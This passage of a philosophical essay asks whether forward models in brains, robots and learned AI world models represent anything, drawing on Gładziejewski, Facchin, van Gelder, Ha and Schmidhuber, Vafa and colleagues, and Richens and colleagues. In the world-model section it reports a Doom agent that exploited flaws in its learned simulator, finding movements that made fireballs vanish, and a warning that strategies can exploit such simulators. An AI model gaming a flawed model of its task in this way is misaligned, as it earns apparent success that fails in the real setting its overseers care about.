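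He illustrates the conditions with a toy car that Robert Cummins invented and Ramsey also discussed. The car has to drive along an S-shaped track. It has a groove of the same shape inside it, and a rudder slides along the groove as the car moves forward. The rudder turns the steering wheel, which turns the front wheels.

**Structural resemblance** requires the state's structure to match that of the thing represented, and the mechanism's success to depend on the match. If someone bends the groove out of shape, the car crashes. Gładziejewski argues that Grush's emulators meet this condition because they work by mimicking the dynamics of the body. An articulated model works this way but a lookup table does not, so whether the brain's forward models meet the condition depends on which kind they are.

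**Action guidance** requires another part of the mechanism, the consumer, to rely on the state. In the car, the consumer is the steering wheel, which has to turn to suit the track, though only the groove guides it. In a forward model, the controller is the consumer, since it uses predictions in place of feedback that has not arrived. Forward models meet this condition more clearly than the others, and it excludes the unused simulator.

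Gładziejewski distinguishes weak from strong decouplability. A state is weakly decouplable if it can guide action while neither it nor its consumer has a causal connection with the thing represented. The car's groove meets this condition because the track never acts on the groove or the steering wheel, although the car as a whole is in contact with the track. A state is strongly decouplable if it can guide action while the whole mechanism has no causal connection with the thing represented. The car would meet this condition if it carried a miniature car and track and used them to test different grooves before it set off.

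The definition of weak decoupling fits an online forward model badly. The track never affects the groove, but the arm does affect the model's estimates, through delayed feedback. The model is cut off from the arm only between corrections, and even then its estimates depend on earlier corrections. Gładziejewski does not need those intervals, because he counts emulators as strongly decouplable on the grounds that they can run off-line for imagery and planning. Murphy's grid did run off-line, but researchers would have to show that the forward models in a particular brain can do so.

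**Error detection** requires that the mechanism can register when a state is wrong. Gładziejewski takes this condition from Mark Bickhard, who argued that an organism can't step outside itself to compare its internal states with the world, but can detect when its actions fail. The car could count how often it bumped into the sides of the track and go back to testing grooves after a certain number of bumps. Or it could measure its distance from the sides and compare this with the distance it had predicted using the miniature car. A Kalman filter uses the second method, since it subtracts the predicted sensory signal from the real one.

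Running a forward model off-line removes the sensory feedback needed to check its predictions. With the feedback gain at zero, a model that overestimates each movement accumulates a little more error with every imagined command, and the system cannot detect it.

The conflict is a matter of degree. In *Predictive coding and representationalism*, Gładziejewski applies the same conditions to predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce the mismatch. According to this theory, the brain gives a mismatch more weight when it estimates that the signals are precise. When it gives mismatches less weight, its model runs more independently of the senses but responds less to its own errors.

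A forward model can still meet both conditions, because they concern its abilities, and it can use different abilities at different times. The car tests its grooves, drives, and goes back to testing if it hits the sides. Murphy can detect a bad prediction when its real arm strikes something.

But this delayed check covers only the actions the system performs. Suppose Murphy's grid wrongly predicts a collision on the shortest route. Murphy rejects that route and takes a longer one, and the arm arrives exactly as predicted. The false prediction determined the choice of route, but feedback from the movement doesn't reveal the error. It would show up only if Murphy later tried the rejected route or made another movement that exposed the same fault in the grid.

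## Arguments that forward models do not represent

Murphy's grid could wrongly predict a collision, which seems to mean that it represented the arm inaccurately. Some philosophers resist this conclusion for forward models in general. They accept that the models make predictions that help control movement, but they think we can explain this without saying that any internal state stands for anything. The best-known example used to support this anti-representationalism is a device for controlling steam engines.

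### The Watt governor

James Watt's governor keeps an engine at a steady speed when its load changes. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing up and out, and a linkage partly closes the throttle valve, so less steam flows and the engine slows down. If the engine becomes too slow, the arms drop and the valve opens.

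At a constant speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the spindle, where

cos θ = *g* / (*l s*²).

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *l* is the length of an arm and *s* is the spindle's speed in radians per second. If the arms are half a metre long and the spindle turns once a second, θ is about 60°. If the spindle turns 10% faster, θ is about 66°.

Tim van Gelder argued in 1995 that the governor does its job without representing the engine's speed. A computer could do the same job by measuring the speed, comparing it with the desired speed and calculating a correction, but the governor has no such steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine affect each other at every moment. Van Gelder accepted that the angle correlates with the speed, though only roughly, since the arms take time to settle after the speed changes. But he held that a representation must stand in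 for something and so enable the system to deal with it appropriately. He thought that equations for the angle and the speed explained the governor fully, and suggested that minds might work more like governors than like computers.

William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, because it carries information about the speed and the valve uses that information. On this view, the angle can be wrong. If a stiff hinge holds the arms at 60° after the engine has sped up by 10%, the valve stays too far open because the angle indicates too low a speed. An opponent can reply that the stiff hinge already explains why the valve stays too far open.

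If Bechtel is right, a forward model's estimate of the hand's position easily counts as a representation, since the controller uses the estimate much as the valve uses the angle. But almost any sensor reading in a control loop would then count too, and prediction would add nothing special. If van Gelder is right about the governor, forward models might still differ from it. Grush agrees that the governor solves its problem without states that have content. But *In defense of some "cartesian" assumption concerning the brain and its operation* (Grush, 2003) argues that anti-representationalists assume the brain controls movement through direct feedback alone, as the governor controls the engine. A forward model provides feedback before the body does, and can run when the body provides none.

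A follower of van Gelder could still describe the forward model as a second, smaller dynamical system connected to the first. Clark and Grush accepted this in 1999 and said the question was which description was more useful to cognitive science. The example of the governor therefore can't establish whether predictors represent, because their states may function differently from the governor's.

### Does the implementation matter?

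The philosopher Francisco Calvo Garzón raised a related objection in a commentary printed with Grush's 2004 article. Grush had said that how an emulator produces its predictions does not matter for control. Calvo Garzón replied that it matters for representation. Depending on the mechanism, Grush might have a theory of representation or only a theory of "(mere) applied forces".

Calvo Garzón considered the dynamic field approach, which describes activity spread over a continuous space, such as the possible directions of a reach. An input can push the field from its resting state into a new pattern that sustains itself. Researchers who use this approach call such patterns representations, but Calvo Garzón thinks the word then means only that the brain turns sensory inputs into neural outputs.

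Calvo Garzón presented Grush with a dilemma. A limb has to pass through the positions between its start and its destination, but activity in a mental task can fade at one point in a dynamic field and reappear at another. If emulators can change only continuously, an articulated model will not explain reasoning or language, which Grush hoped to cover eventually. He would then need something like a lookup table, which Calvo Garzón considers biologically implausible. If emulators can jump, dynamic fields might explain how they do it, but their states would be representations only in the weak sense.

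Grush replied that the dilemma assumes a single mechanism, whereas the brain may have many emulators, some articulated and some not, some changing continuously and some in jumps. This answers the dilemma but leaves open whether a dynamical emulator represents anything. Grush also says that an emulator represents the body because the controller uses it as a stand-in, driving it with the same kinds of commands it sends to the body. He adds that this use may consist of dynamical coupling, so his account is compatible with a discovery that the brain's emulators are dynamic fields.

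In another commentary, Barbara Webb, who builds robots to study insect behaviour, gave a concrete example of the worry about implementation. When a fly turns, the scene sweeps across its eyes, and the fly has to distinguish this from a sweep caused by a gust of wind. To predict the sweep exactly, it would need a model of its muscles, wings, body and eyes, and even of the contrast in the scene. But a signal proportional to the turn might be good enough. Locusts have a still simpler mechanism, in which motor areas just inhibit the visual response during a rapid movement. Webb doubts that this counts as an internal model, although the signal has the same place in the control loop as an emulator's prediction. A diagram of the loop therefore can't show whether a mechanism models anything.

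### A robot that predicts its own sensors

Facchin (2021), in *Predictive processing and anti-representationalism*, examines a working predictor in detail. His target is predictive processing, which extends predictive coding into a general theory of the mind. According to this theory, the brain predicts the sensations of a movement, and the body moves to make the prediction come true. The brain does not calculate motor commands and then predict their effects.

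Many supporters of the theory think that its predictive models represent the world. Facchin takes three conditions from their own writings:

- **Definite content about the world.** The state must stand for a particular thing out there, not for a state of the senses or for "this or that". It therefore has to escape the distance and disjunction problems.
- **Exploitable structural correspondence.** The state must get this content from a match that affects processing and matters to the system's tasks.
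- **Agreement with the mathematics.** If a signal's value is one brightness minus another, any account of what it stands for must be consistent with that subtraction.

Facchin accepts his opponents' theory of content for the sake of argument, and concludes that a state is not a representation if the theory assigns it no suitable content. Philosophers usually assume instead that the state represents something, and reject a theory that doesn't specify what.

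His example is a network that Simon Bovet designed to control robots. It contains a small net for each sense and another for the motors, and each net has five groups of neurons:

| Group | What its activity reflects |
|---|---|
| Current state | The present state of the sensor or motor |
| Delayed state | The same thing one time step earlier |
| State change | The difference between the current and delayed states |
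| Virtual state | The state predicted from activity in the other nets |
| Virtual change | The difference between the current and predicted states, which is the prediction error |

Learning changes only the connections between nets. Suppose the camera image usually expands while the motors push forward. The neurons for that visual change and that motor state then fire together, and the network strengthens the connection from the corresponding virtual change neurons in the visual net to the corresponding virtual state neurons in the motor net. Later, if the network predicts a larger image than the camera provides, the error makes the motor net predict a forward push. This prediction drives the motors directly, so the robot moves forward and the error shrinks. There are no separate motor commands, so the network is a forward model only in the sense that it predicts the sensory results of movement.

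Bovet tested the network on a problem that crickets face. A female cricket turns towards a singing male. When she turns left, the scene moves right across her eyes, which would normally trigger a reflex that turns her back. Experiments suggest that she avoids this by predicting the visual movement and using the prediction to suppress the reflex.

The "cricket" robot had nets for hearing, vision, motors and battery level, though its hardware required a light instead of a sound. During training, its battery level rose whenever it reached the light. Bovet then raised the predicted battery level. The resulting error spread through the other nets, which predicted the signals that usually accompany an approach to the light. The robot then drove to the light.

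Next, Bovet added noise to the motor net, which made the robot swerve. When he removed the connections between the motor and visual nets, the robot could not predict the visual movement that its swerves caused. The prediction error triggered the reflex, and the robot zigzagged and often failed to reach the source. With the connections in place, it predicted the movement, the reflex did not interfere, and it reached the source quickly.

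### What the robot's parts correspond to

Facchin first looks for representations in the patterns of activity. These probably match something in the robot's surroundings, since structural matches are easy to find. Whether the network exploits a match depends on its tasks, which the designer of an artificial network sets. Bovet defined the tasks of this network entirely in terms of sensors and motors. For example, each neuron for the current visual state is supposed to match the brightness of one pixel. The network can therefore exploit a match with the pixels, but a match with something in the world beyond the camera, such as the light source, has no bearing on the tasks that Bovet specified.

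Facchin says that the robot as a whole has no task that concerns the world, because Bovet wrote that he gave his robots no particular task, and learning did not give them one either. On the theories Facchin considers, learning creates functions through feedback or by selecting among alternatives, but this network only strengthened connections between neurons that fired together.

The connections do not represent the world either. They store how sensor and motor states are associated, and their weights depend only on activity inside the network. Even if they stood for things in the world, each would contribute to many learned associations, while a structural correspondence pairs each part of the model with just one thing. Allowing one part to stand for several things would bring back the disjunction problem. The same conclusion holds for the whole network, because only sensor and motor states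 matter to its tasks.

This argument depends heavily on what Bovet wrote. If he had said that he built the robot to find the light, the robot would have had a task in the world, even though its circuits would be the same. A live cricket has a task without any such statement, because natural selection presumably preserved its predictor for helping females reach males.

Facchin replies that predictive processing gives even natural brains only the task of reducing prediction error. The theory's supporters describe some visual illusions as optimal percepts. If the brain's task were to track the world, he argues, an illusion would be a malfunction and could not be optimal. This does not follow, because an estimate can be both optimal and wrong about the world. In the Kalman filter, the best gain is the one that keeps errors about the hand's position as small as possible on average, but even with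 that gain the filter often misjudges the position.

Facchin also argues against sensory content, on the ground that a state can't be wrong if it stands for whatever sensory condition triggers it. That is true of a detector, but the reading that a network predicts does not trigger the prediction. If the network predicts that the image will shift by ten pixels and it shifts by four, the prediction is wrong about the image. Facchin adds that neuropsychologists say the fusiform face area represents faces, not face-shaped images on the retina. But Bovet described the neurons in his network as representing sensor and motor signals. The robot seems to have no model of crickets, lights or mazes, but it may well represent its own upcoming sensor readings.

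### Larger networks and off-line models

The scope of the verdict is less clear. Facchin (2021) makes the same argument in his dissertation, *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, and maintains there that no added ingredient would force him to revise the verdict. In the article, he is more cautious and says that he can't prove the general claim.

Facchin argues that adding layers to a forward model would not make it represent the world, because a higher layer predicts only the activity of the layer below it, so its content is still about the senses. But what a network learns to predict does not limit what its states can correspond to. Othello-GPT also learned only to predict its next input, and it developed states that matched the board and affected its moves.

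Mark Wexler's commentary on Grush gives a reason to expect such states in a good predictor. If the eye only rotates, the image slides across the retina, and the current image and the command are enough to predict the next one. But if the head moves sideways past a cube, the image also changes shape. Many different objects could have produced the first image, and each would produce a different second one, so an accurate prediction requires information about the object's three-dimensional shape. Wexler suspects that all the brain's predictors use such information, whereas Bovet's robots could predict from simpler regularities.

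A Kalman filter that estimates the hand's position also differs from Bovet's network, which relates sensor and motor states directly to one another. The network doesn't represent anything beyond those states, but we can infer little from this about such a filter.

Facchin has two further objections to matches found in larger networks. He says that each activation pattern is a separate vehicle, so the match belongs to a collection of vehicles and not to a single representation. He also argues that the connections should be part of whatever does the representing, since changing them can make a network more accurate. Neither objection seems decisive. Against the first, a system can compare patterns with one another, as the delivery robot compared distances between its points. Against the second, better surveying instruments make a map more accurate without being part of the map. Facchin also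 calls his own evidence about higher layers circumstantial.

Facchin also denies that off-line use would make forward models representations. Another of Bovet's robots learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, where a touch signal showed which way to turn. The network learned to predict a shift in the scene after the touch, and the robot turned to produce that shift, which led it to the reward. Facchin considers the task representation-hungry because the reward was absent when the robot started. However, unlike Murphy, the robot never tried out both turns internally before choosing one. Its success came from a learned response, like the habitual path around the missing sideboard, so it is not evidence about off-line planning.

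Facchin adds that if the same machinery handles both perception and off-line thought, it must represent in both cases or in neither. This seems right, but then evidence from off-line use, such as Murphy's planning, also supports the view that the machinery represents during perception.

### Anticipation as part of the action

Gallagher (2015), in *Re-presenting representations*, gives a different reason for denying that forward models represent. When someone catches a ball, they anticipate the next moment before feedback from it arrives, but this anticipation also depends on feedback from the moment before and on the continued sight of the ball. Gallagher concludes that the anticipation is part of the action and can't be decoupled from it. If the same neural process occurs in imagination, it is no longer part of the action. Clark and Grush had themselves admitted that basic motor emulation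 can't be fully decoupled from its input.

Mark Rowlands answered that misrepresentation is all the decoupling that representation requires. A fielder whose fingers go up when they should have gone down has failed to track the ball, and the movement is to that extent decoupled from it. Gallagher replied that decoupling does not require misrepresentation, since a person can imagine an action without misrepresenting anything.

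That example shows that decoupling doesn't require error, but it doesn't show that representation requires strong decoupling. The prism glasses case suggests that representation doesn't require it. So even if anticipation is part of the action, as Gallagher claims, whether anticipation represents is still an open question.

In Wolpert and colleagues' account of arm movements in the dark, for example, the anticipation was part of the movement throughout, yet its errors explain why people misjudged where their hand was. Gallagher would prefer a dynamical explanation, and suspects that "representation" only stands in for a missing explanation. But this account specifies what the estimate is, how it changes and which error results.

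### Covariation and content

In their 2013 book *Radicalizing Enactivism*, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin argue that a state can carry information about something without having content about it. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings do not represent the tree as fifty years old, and they can't misrepresent its age. A state has content only if there are conditions under which it would be correct, and Hutto and Myin argue that covariation alone never supplies these conditions, however reliable or useful to an organism it is. A forward model's output may covary with the feedback that arrives later, but on their view this does not make the output a representation of the arm.

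The critics are right that covariation is not enough for representation. Grush agrees that causal and informational links are insufficient, and bases content on use, as in the case of the second chessboard. The controller only has to use the emulator in place of the body, so Grush's account does not need an interpreter inside the brain.

Hutto and Myin can answer that using a state can succeed or fail without the state being true or false, just as a key can fail to turn without being false. A forward model differs from a key because its estimate has a particular value. If the controller relies on an estimate of 12 cm when the hand is at 13 cm, the reach should go wrong in a predictable direction and by a predictable amount. We explain the error by comparing the estimate with the hand's position. This is a reason to think the estimate can be correct or incorrect, though Hutto and Myin could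 still say that we make this comparison and the brain doesn't.

### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

Thomson and Piccinini dispute the starting point of this debate in *Neural Representations Observed* (2018). They argue that representations are as real as neurons because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them in the laboratory, including those involved in motor control, and do not just propose them to explain behaviour.

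In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, Facchin replies that nobody has observed structural representations, the kind that work like maps or models. He applies Gładziejewski's four conditions to the brain. A single neuron's response does not meet them because it has no obvious parts that match the parts of a stimulus. Neuroscientists do not say, for instance, that the first spike in a burst stands for the left end of a bar.

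Facchin concludes from an experiment on rats that the layout of maps in the cortex does not itself guide action, although these maps look more promising as representations. The "homunculus" in the sensory cortex has roughly the layout of the body, with neighbouring areas responding to neighbouring parts. Hartmann and colleagues gave rats infrared sensors connected to this region, in arrangements that either followed the layout or ignored it. All the rats learned to use the sensors well, although those with scrambled arrangements took longer. Facchin acknowledges that the experiment also changed which sensor each neuron received its input from.

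The motor cortex seems even less like a neat map. Chakrabarty and Martin found that the number of sites controlling more than one limb increased after birth, while control of movement improved. A good structural correspondence should pair each site with one body part, so Facchin takes this as evidence that performance improves as the correspondence gets worse. Place cells raise a similar problem because they also respond to smells, touch and the timing of events.

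These findings count against a simple map made of single neurons, but a forward model doesn't have to be such a map. Artificial networks often represent a variable along a direction involving many units, each of which also responds to other things. The brain could similarly encode an elbow angle across a population of neurons with mixed responses. Facchin rejects whole activation spaces as representational vehicles too, but the homunculus experiments don't test encoding across a population, because they concern where neurons lie and not how their joint activity affects later processing.

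The two papers also disagree less than their titles suggest. Facchin acknowledges that Thomson and Piccinini do not base their account on structural representations. Neuroscientists may have observed states that carry information and guide movement, but not an articulated model of the arm.

### Evidence that would decide a case

To decide whether a mechanism represents, a researcher has to rule out simpler mechanisms that would produce the same behaviour. Bovet's robot might have reached the source just as well if every turn had switched off the reflex, as in Webb's locusts. Pushing the robot during a turn would distinguish the two mechanisms. If the network predicts the visual movement caused by the turn, the movement caused by the push is left unexplained and the reflex can correct for it, which it can't do if the network has switched it off.

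If the mechanism does predict, it may still predict only sensor readings. To test this, the researcher could fit a lens that doubles how far the image moves and let the system relearn. For the same turn of the body, states that predict readings should then change, while states that estimate the turn should stay the same and a later step should learn the new conversion. This would distinguish Bovet's kind of predictor from the kind in the Kalman filter.

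The researcher also needs to change the estimate and observe how the controller responds. If a pattern means the hand is at 12 cm, shifting it to the pattern for 13 cm should make a reach to 20 cm stop about 1 cm short, provided no feedback corrects it. Shifts of other sizes, and reaches to other targets, should produce matching errors. Romano and colleagues used light to alter relay neurons between the cerebellum and the cortex, but this test would require setting the activity to the value for a particular whisker position. If the mouse then moved as though the whisker were there, that would be good evidence that the activity represents that position. If the movement only became weaker or more erratic, the result would fit equally well with a mechanism that applies forces.

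## Learned world models judged by the criteria

Many artificial agents now include learned forward models, usually called "world models". According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term is still ambiguous and covers everything from small predictors of an agent's next state to video generators and learned simulators.

Much of the confusion about learned world models comes from mixing two situations. In the first, engineers build a simulator as a separate module, train it to predict, and connect it to the part of the agent that chooses actions, so they know from the design where the model is and what uses it. In the second, researchers train a network for another task, such as continuing a list of moves, and suspect that a world model has formed inside it. They then have to find the model and show that the network uses it.

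### A definition for models inside networks

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, wrote a definition for suspected models of this kind. They illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world *w* is a living room, a camera α turns it into an input, and the first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the input into an internal state. The suspected model is the robot's position on a floor plan. A map *g* reads this position off the internal state, and a map φ reads it off the room itself. The two must agree, at least approximately:

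*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

Almost any network would satisfy this equation for some choice of maps, so Li and colleagues add conditions:

- **Simple.** Both maps must come from a class that the researcher fixed in advance, such as linear functions of the internal state. Otherwise the researcher could choose any *g* and call whatever it produced a world model.
- **Learned.** No equally simple map can read the model straight from the input. This excludes structure that the data already contained in an easy form. Word co-occurrences contain a rough linear map of the world, so Li and colleagues would want more evidence before calling the geography inside a language model learned.
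- **Emergent.** No equally simple map can read the model from the output. If a network's task is to label the sentiment of reviews, finding sentiment inside it is no surprise.
- **Causal.** The model must predict some aspect of the output, including when a researcher changes the internal state. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The network wrote positive text when they fixed the neuron at one and negative text when they fixed it at zero.

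They also allow for local models, which work only in some situations, and suspect that these are the most anyone will find in a general-purpose system.

The definition covers carrying information and being used, and it loosely covers structure by requiring the model to be a simplified image of the world. It has no separate condition for being wrong, and it does not require the model to run without feedback or to predict the results of actions. Good performance alone is not enough. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues see no point in calling that a model of the game.

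Roboticists define world models differently. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) requires a world model to estimate how the external world will change, including what would happen if the robot pushed or grasped something. The vacuum cleaner's position on the floor plan would qualify under the first definition but not this one, because it concerns only the present. Conversely, Li and colleagues note that a network built as a simulator need not contain a world model in their sense.

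### An agent that learned in a dream

The best-known built-in simulator is in *World Models*, where Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to survive in a room from the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side shoot fireballs, which the agent must dodge. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average score is more than 750.

The agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into 64 numbers. A memory network uses these numbers and the agent's action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent will die. A small controller chooses the action. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the first two networks on 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. They then disconnected the game and fed the memory network's predictions back to it in place of new frames. The controller learned to survive entirely inside this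 "dream", and they then tested it in the real game.

The memory network predicts a range of possible next frames, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the dream picks among them. The choice of temperature mattered a great deal:

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
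| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random in the real game scored 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the monsters in the dream never fired, so the controller survived almost to the end without learning to dodge. In early experiments, the controller also found movements that made fireballs vanish as they formed. The controller had access to the memory network's hidden states, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory.

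These flaws are good examples of misrepresentation. The simulator predicted that a certain movement would put out a fireball, and the controller came to rely on that movement. In the real game the fireball keeps coming, and the false prediction explains why the strategy fails. The scores also illustrate why a system cannot check a forward model off-line. The controllers did best in the dream at the temperatures where they did worst in the real game, and the researchers could identify the best temperature only by testing the controllers in the real game.

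A module can be connected to a controller and still contribute little, so a useful test is to compare the controller's performance with and without it. In a car racing game, Ha and Schmidhuber gave one controller only the compressed current frame, and it averaged 632 points. Another also received the memory network's hidden state and averaged 906, enough to solve the task. However, neither the racing agent nor the Doom agent compared possible futures while it played. Grush describes a chess player who tries out moves on a second board before making one. The Doom agent's training resembles this more than its play does.

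Agents have since learned much harder tasks in this way. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues described Dreamer 4, which learned a simulator of Minecraft from recorded play and practised only inside it. It then obtained diamonds in the real game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, though it succeeded in under 1% of its attempts. Other systems do compare possible futures before they act. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in a survey also titled *World Models*, describe LCDrive, a driving system that alternates between proposing an action and predicting its consequences before it chooses a trajectory. This is much closer to the second chessboard. A researcher could test whether the predictions matter by scrambling them and checking whether LCDrive chooses worse trajectories.

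The problem with the Doom dream persists. Wang and colleagues warn that a learned simulator may be good enough to rank strategies but unsafe to use for improving them, since a strategy can exploit the simulator's flaws.

### Prediction as a by-product

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, investigated whether a simulator would form without being trained to predict. Their method, observational dropout, withholds most real observations from the agent. At each step, the agent receives a real observation with probability *p*. Otherwise it receives the output of an internal network, which takes the agent's previous observation and action as input. The part that chooses actions cannot distinguish between the two. Training rewards only success at the task.

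One task is to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. The agent could still do this with *p* at 10%, and it succeeded about half the time with *p* at 5%. The internal network had apparently learned to fill the gaps. But the agent might have succeeded without real predictions. Because the internal network and the original controller learned together, the network's output might have helped that controller without resembling what the agent would have observed.

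To check, Freeman and colleagues trained a new controller entirely inside the internal network and then tested it on the real cart. The new controller could not have developed a shared code with the network. When *p* had been very low, controllers trained in some of the networks could swing the real pole up and balance it briefly. When *p* had been high, no useful simulator formed because the agent did not need one.

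The simulators were accurate only where the task required it. In one simulator, the pole came to rest at a tilt. The original agent could tolerate this error because balancing the pole takes only an occasional look at the real one, whereas swinging it up is harder. In another task, an agent moved around a grid to collect apples and avoid fires, and a typical internal network predicted the view correctly only for moves down and to the right. Agents with a different type of network did almost as well, although the researchers could not interpret that network's outputs at all.

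Successful off-line running is some evidence that the internal state is useful, but weak evidence that the model is accurate, because even an almost arbitrarily wrong model can be good enough for an easy task. Freeman and colleagues showed that if you pick the equations for a nearly upright pole at random and design a controller to balance that imaginary pole, the controller will often balance the real one. The test with a new controller is more informative, because it requires the simulator's outputs to resemble real observations in ways that matter.

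### A street map of Manhattan

Good predictions are again a weak test of whether a network contains a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

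In their main experiment, the researchers trained language models from scratch on directions through Manhattan. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "east, north". Some models learned from the shortest routes between places, and others from random routes. When asked for directions between new pairs of places, the model trained on shortest routes gave the shortest path 97% of the time.

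Vafa and colleagues then tested for an underlying map. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination can legally continue in the same ways. A model with a coherent map should therefore allow the same continuations after both, and different continuations after routes that lead to different places. They counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%.

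| Test | Shortest-route model | Random-route model |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Linear probe identifies the current intersection | 91% | 99% |
| Same continuations allowed after two routes to one place | 10% | 50% |
| Continuations that distinguish two places recognised | 20% | 100% |

Both models carry information about where the traveller is, but they often treat the same place differently depending on how the traveller got there. A map reconstructed from the random-route model's directions contained streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers. Occasional slips do not explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to directions from the real map produced a map that looked much more like Manhattan.

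The models differed in practice when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The shortest-route model reached its destination 99% of the time without detours, 66% when they replaced 1% of turns, and 6% when they replaced 10%. The random-route model did far better, still succeeding about half the time when they replaced 75% of its turns. The results for Othello were similar. A model trained on random games passed both tests, while one trained on championship games did poorly on them and failed immediately when the researchers forced unexpected moves.

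The impossible map does not show that the random-route model represents nothing. The test of two routes to one place is strict, because a model fails if it allows even one continuation after one route but not the other. A map can contain many errors and still represent a place, and this model tracked its location well enough to recover from most detours. The evidence for a map in the shortest-route model is much weaker. The experiment did not change the states that the probes read, so it does not show whether either model uses them.

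Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, help explain the difference by distinguishing two kinds of model. A model of the environment predicts what would follow any action, while a joint model predicts only the actions and observations that actually occur together, and can be much simpler. In their example, an agent can either toss a hidden coin again or leave it alone, and after each action it receives an unreliable hint about which side is up. A model of the environment has to allow for the agent leaving the coin alone for any length of time, so it needs infinitely many states to record how confident the agent should be after each series of hints. If the agent never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, a joint model needs only a few states.

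Shortest routes contain no wrong turns. A network trained on them could learn to continue such routes without learning what to do after a wrong turn, and it would then fail on detours. Random routes include every sort of turn, so a network trained on them is more likely to learn a model of the streets themselves.

### Planets without Newton

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, whether a network that predicts the positions of planets has learned the laws that govern their motion. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

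The researchers then trained the network further on small sets of examples with a new quantity to predict. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine where they go next. If the network had organised its knowledge around these quantities, it should have learned simple functions of them easily and generalised sensibly. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different physical states and different answers for similar ones.

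The researchers also trained the network to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which under Newton's law is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. They then used software to search for the formula that best fit the network's predictions. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a comparison model that was given the true masses, positions and velocities.

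Force is a slightly unfair target because it depends on the planet's mass, which has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Recording the mass would therefore have helped the network little in training, while the comparison model received it directly. But this does not easily explain why three of the five formulas left out distance altogether.

The result also doesn't show what the network does represent. It might represent positions and directions of travel without representing forces, just as Kepler's calculations were about planets and predicted their motion accurately before Newton had a theory of gravity. The experiment tests what a network learns next, and a network could use a state for its original task but fail to build on it when learning a new one. Intervening on the network's present states would show what they do.

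When Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the right legal moves. The researchers suggest that the networks recover just enough of the board to determine which moves are legal. Earlier work had used probes to read nearly the whole board from Othello-GPT, so a network may not rely on the board that researchers can read from it when it learns something new.

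### What a capable agent must contain

The taxi and orbit networks learned narrow tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that if an agent can pursue a wide range of goals, an accurate model of its environment can be recovered from its choices.

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and the paper uses "world model" to mean these probabilities. The agent's goal and what has happened so far fully determine its choices. A goal can be a chain of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several chains. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

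In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely a robot's push is to open a door. The researcher gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can press a red button and then have at most *k* of its next 100 pushes succeed, or press a blue button and then have more than *k* succeed. A competent robot presses the button for the likelier outcome. If it switches from blue to red when *k* reaches about 70, the door must open about 70% of the time. The researcher learns this without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

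If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the researcher's estimate, the error is at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a true probability of 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 20% on goals of up to 101 steps gives an estimate within about 0.06. With goals of up to 401 steps, the estimate is within about 0.03. The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate result of an action. Richens and colleagues proved that no procedure can recover any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

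"Contain" has a limited meaning here. Richens and colleagues state that the theorem proves a model is encoded in the agent's policy, meaning its choices for every goal and history, but does not show that the agent uses the model to plan. An enormous lookup table that lists the best action for every goal and situation would also contain a world model in this sense, because the researcher could offer it the same bets and calculate how often the door opens. Yet no entry has to stand for that probability, and the table never uses it to choose an action. Li and colleagues would reject such a table for the same reason as the one for tic-tac-toe.

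The theorem is therefore a strong result about carrying information, and in one respect it is stronger than a typical probing result, because the recovery procedure is the same for every agent and is not trained on facts about the world. The procedure cannot supply the answer itself, as a language model that translates activations sometimes does. But it recovers the information from the agent's choices as a whole, not from any internal state.

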